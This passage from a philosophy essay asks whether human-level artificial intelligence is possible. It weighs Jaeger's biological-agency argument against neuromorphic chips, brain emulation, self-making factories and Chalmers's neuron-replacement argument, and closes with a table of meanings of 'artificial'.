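Larger cultures might do more, but clumps of brain tissue more than a few millimetres thick tend to die in the middle because they have no blood vessels. Solving that problem would also make the result less artificial. An entire human brain grown in a laboratory with a blood supply and a body would probably have human-level intelligence, but making one would be closer to human reproduction than to inventing an artificial intelligence.

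### Brain-like chips and emulated brains

Neuromorphic chips are electronic circuits modelled on neurons. Many communicate in brief pulses and keep memory and processing close together, whereas ordinary computers separate the two. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, contains about 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Jaeger called such hardware "a tiny first step" towards what he thinks AI needs. He had hardly changed his mind by July 2026, when he said in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), that hardware which maintains and manufactures itself was not on the horizon and that nobody was actively pursuing it.

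Many neuromorphic chips, including Intel's, are digital, so an ordinary computer could imitate them step by step, only more slowly. They are therefore still computing, and premise 2 applies to them. Others are analogue and work with continuously varying voltages, so they don't strictly follow exact steps on symbols. An intelligence built from these might be a counterexample to premise 3. But factories make even analogue chips, and people replace them when they fail, so they don't meet Jaeger's biological conditions for agency any more than a laptop does.

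Analogue hardware could partly meet the condition about code and machinery. The evolved circuits that Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe worked much less well on a different chip, so nobody could simply copy them like a program. Their software and hardware were hard to separate, although the chip wasn't alive and didn't make itself.

Whole brain emulation takes the opposite approach and copies a brain into software. In the usual proposal, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, scan them, and use the scans to build a working model. In 2025 neuroscientists published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million connections between neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a map of the connections does not record everything a neuron does.

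An emulation on a digital computer would meet none of Jaeger's conditions because it would be a program, and he would say that it only simulates a mind. It is the only one of these four routes that his argument rules out entirely. It could still produce human-level work unless that work depends on something the emulation lacks.

### A factory that makes itself

Engineers might instead give a program control of the factory that makes its hardware. Jaeger objects that something must also make the factory's machines, and something else must make that, so someone outside eventually has to supply a part.

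A cell avoids the same regress because its parts make one another. Machines could in principle do so too. If a factory's robots and machine tools made and repaired every part of the factory, including its computers and power supply, its parts would make one another much as a cell's do. People would have to build the first set of machines, just as chemists would have to build the first synthetic cell. No such factory exists, and computer chips currently depend on a vast network of suppliers, so the practical objection is much stronger than the objection from regress.

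Such a factory would be a problem for the agency argument even though it contained a digital computer. If human-level intelligence requires agency, and the factory is an agent because it maintains itself, then its intelligence does not come from computation alone, and premise 3 is false of the factory. If its intelligence comes entirely from the program, then self-maintenance adds nothing to intelligence, and the biological case for premise 1 fails.

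### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, connects brains and machines by a series of small steps. His argument is about conscious experience and not agency:

1. Suppose that a silicon system with exactly the same organisation as a conscious brain had no experience.
2. Turn the brain into that system by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job.
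3. Experience must then either vanish suddenly or fade away.
4. If it vanished suddenly, a single chip could switch off everything a person saw and heard, which is hard to believe.
5. If it faded, someone halfway through would see a dull pink and sincerely report a bright red. He would be thinking clearly and yet be completely wrong about his own experience.
6. Since both outcomes are very implausible, the silicon system probably has experience after all.

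One can make a similar argument about agency. A woman decides to leave her job because it keeps her away from her children. If chips had replaced all her neurons and she still made the same decision for the same reason, it would be odd to say that her decisions had at some point stopped being hers. But a critic who thinks agency requires life doesn't have to say that, because the rest of her body would still be alive, and her silicon brain would help keep it going, much as a pacemaker does. To remove everything living, someone would have to replace all her other cells too, which the computer scientist Hans Moravec proposed in 1988.

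In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger compares these arguments to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. He thinks replacement works for ships because a plank has a fixed shape and a fixed job. A neuron is a living cell that grows, maintains itself and responds differently depending on its history and surroundings. He argues that nobody could list everything it might do, so nobody could know that a chip did all of it. He adds that each swap takes time and that the organism has to stay alive throughout. A mind might therefore be lost during the procedure, and only an experiment could show whether this happens.

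The objection about interruption is weak. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain shows no electrical activity, and many patients recover as the same people. Their cells stay alive throughout, but these recoveries still show that a mind can survive a pause in the brain's signalling. Jaeger also says the argument assumes that neurons affect one another only through electrical impulses, but Chalmers doesn't assume this. His chips handle chemical signals as well, and he would replace the brain's other cells if they turned out to matter.

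Jaeger's point about the open-ended list is better, but it doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, which applies to a silicon system only *if* it has the same organisation as the brain. Chalmers says that if silicon could not do a neuron's job, the principle would not apply to silicon systems. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, agrees that the principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells could have the required organisation. Jaeger and Chalmers therefore disagree mainly about whether a device could do everything relevant that a neuron does. Chalmers sees little evidence that it couldn't. Jaeger thinks that no device of the present kind could, partly because he counts a neuron's self-maintenance among its functions. For Chalmers, the device needs to copy self-maintenance only if it affects the brain's causal organisation at the level that determines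 behaviour.

Mogensen grants in his own reply that the replacement is possible. Suppose experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and only living tissue counts as a brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear whether the thing in the skull is still a brain, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether the person is conscious, so nobody is definitely seeing pink while reporting red. This is a better defence of the biological view than Jaeger's, although it works only if consciousness can have vague boundaries. A defender of biological agency could likewise say there may be no fact about whether the woman's decisions are still her own.

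Jaeger was more conciliatory in the podcast. He granted that someone with a few artificial neurons would remain the same person, at least for a while, and said he was not arguing that complete replacement is impossible. He said that to prove it possible, somebody would have to do it, using devices that could improvise as living cells do. He also accepted that people might one day build a device with judgement of its own. If they did, he and Chalmers could both accept that something artificial had a mind.

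| Meaning of "artificial" | Is premise 3 true? | Is human-level artificial intelligence possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Designed and made by people, like lamplight or a synthetic diamond | No reason to think so. A synthetic organism would not be a program. | The biological argument does not rule it out. Jaeger expects it from a biological laboratory, if from anywhere. |
| An imitation, like a silk flower or a glass diamond | It makes no difference. | No, by definition. The imitation might still do all of a person's intellectual work. |
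| A program on a digital computer | Yes, by definition. | No, if premises 1 and 2 are both true of the same kind of agency. If either is false, the agency argument does not rule it out. |
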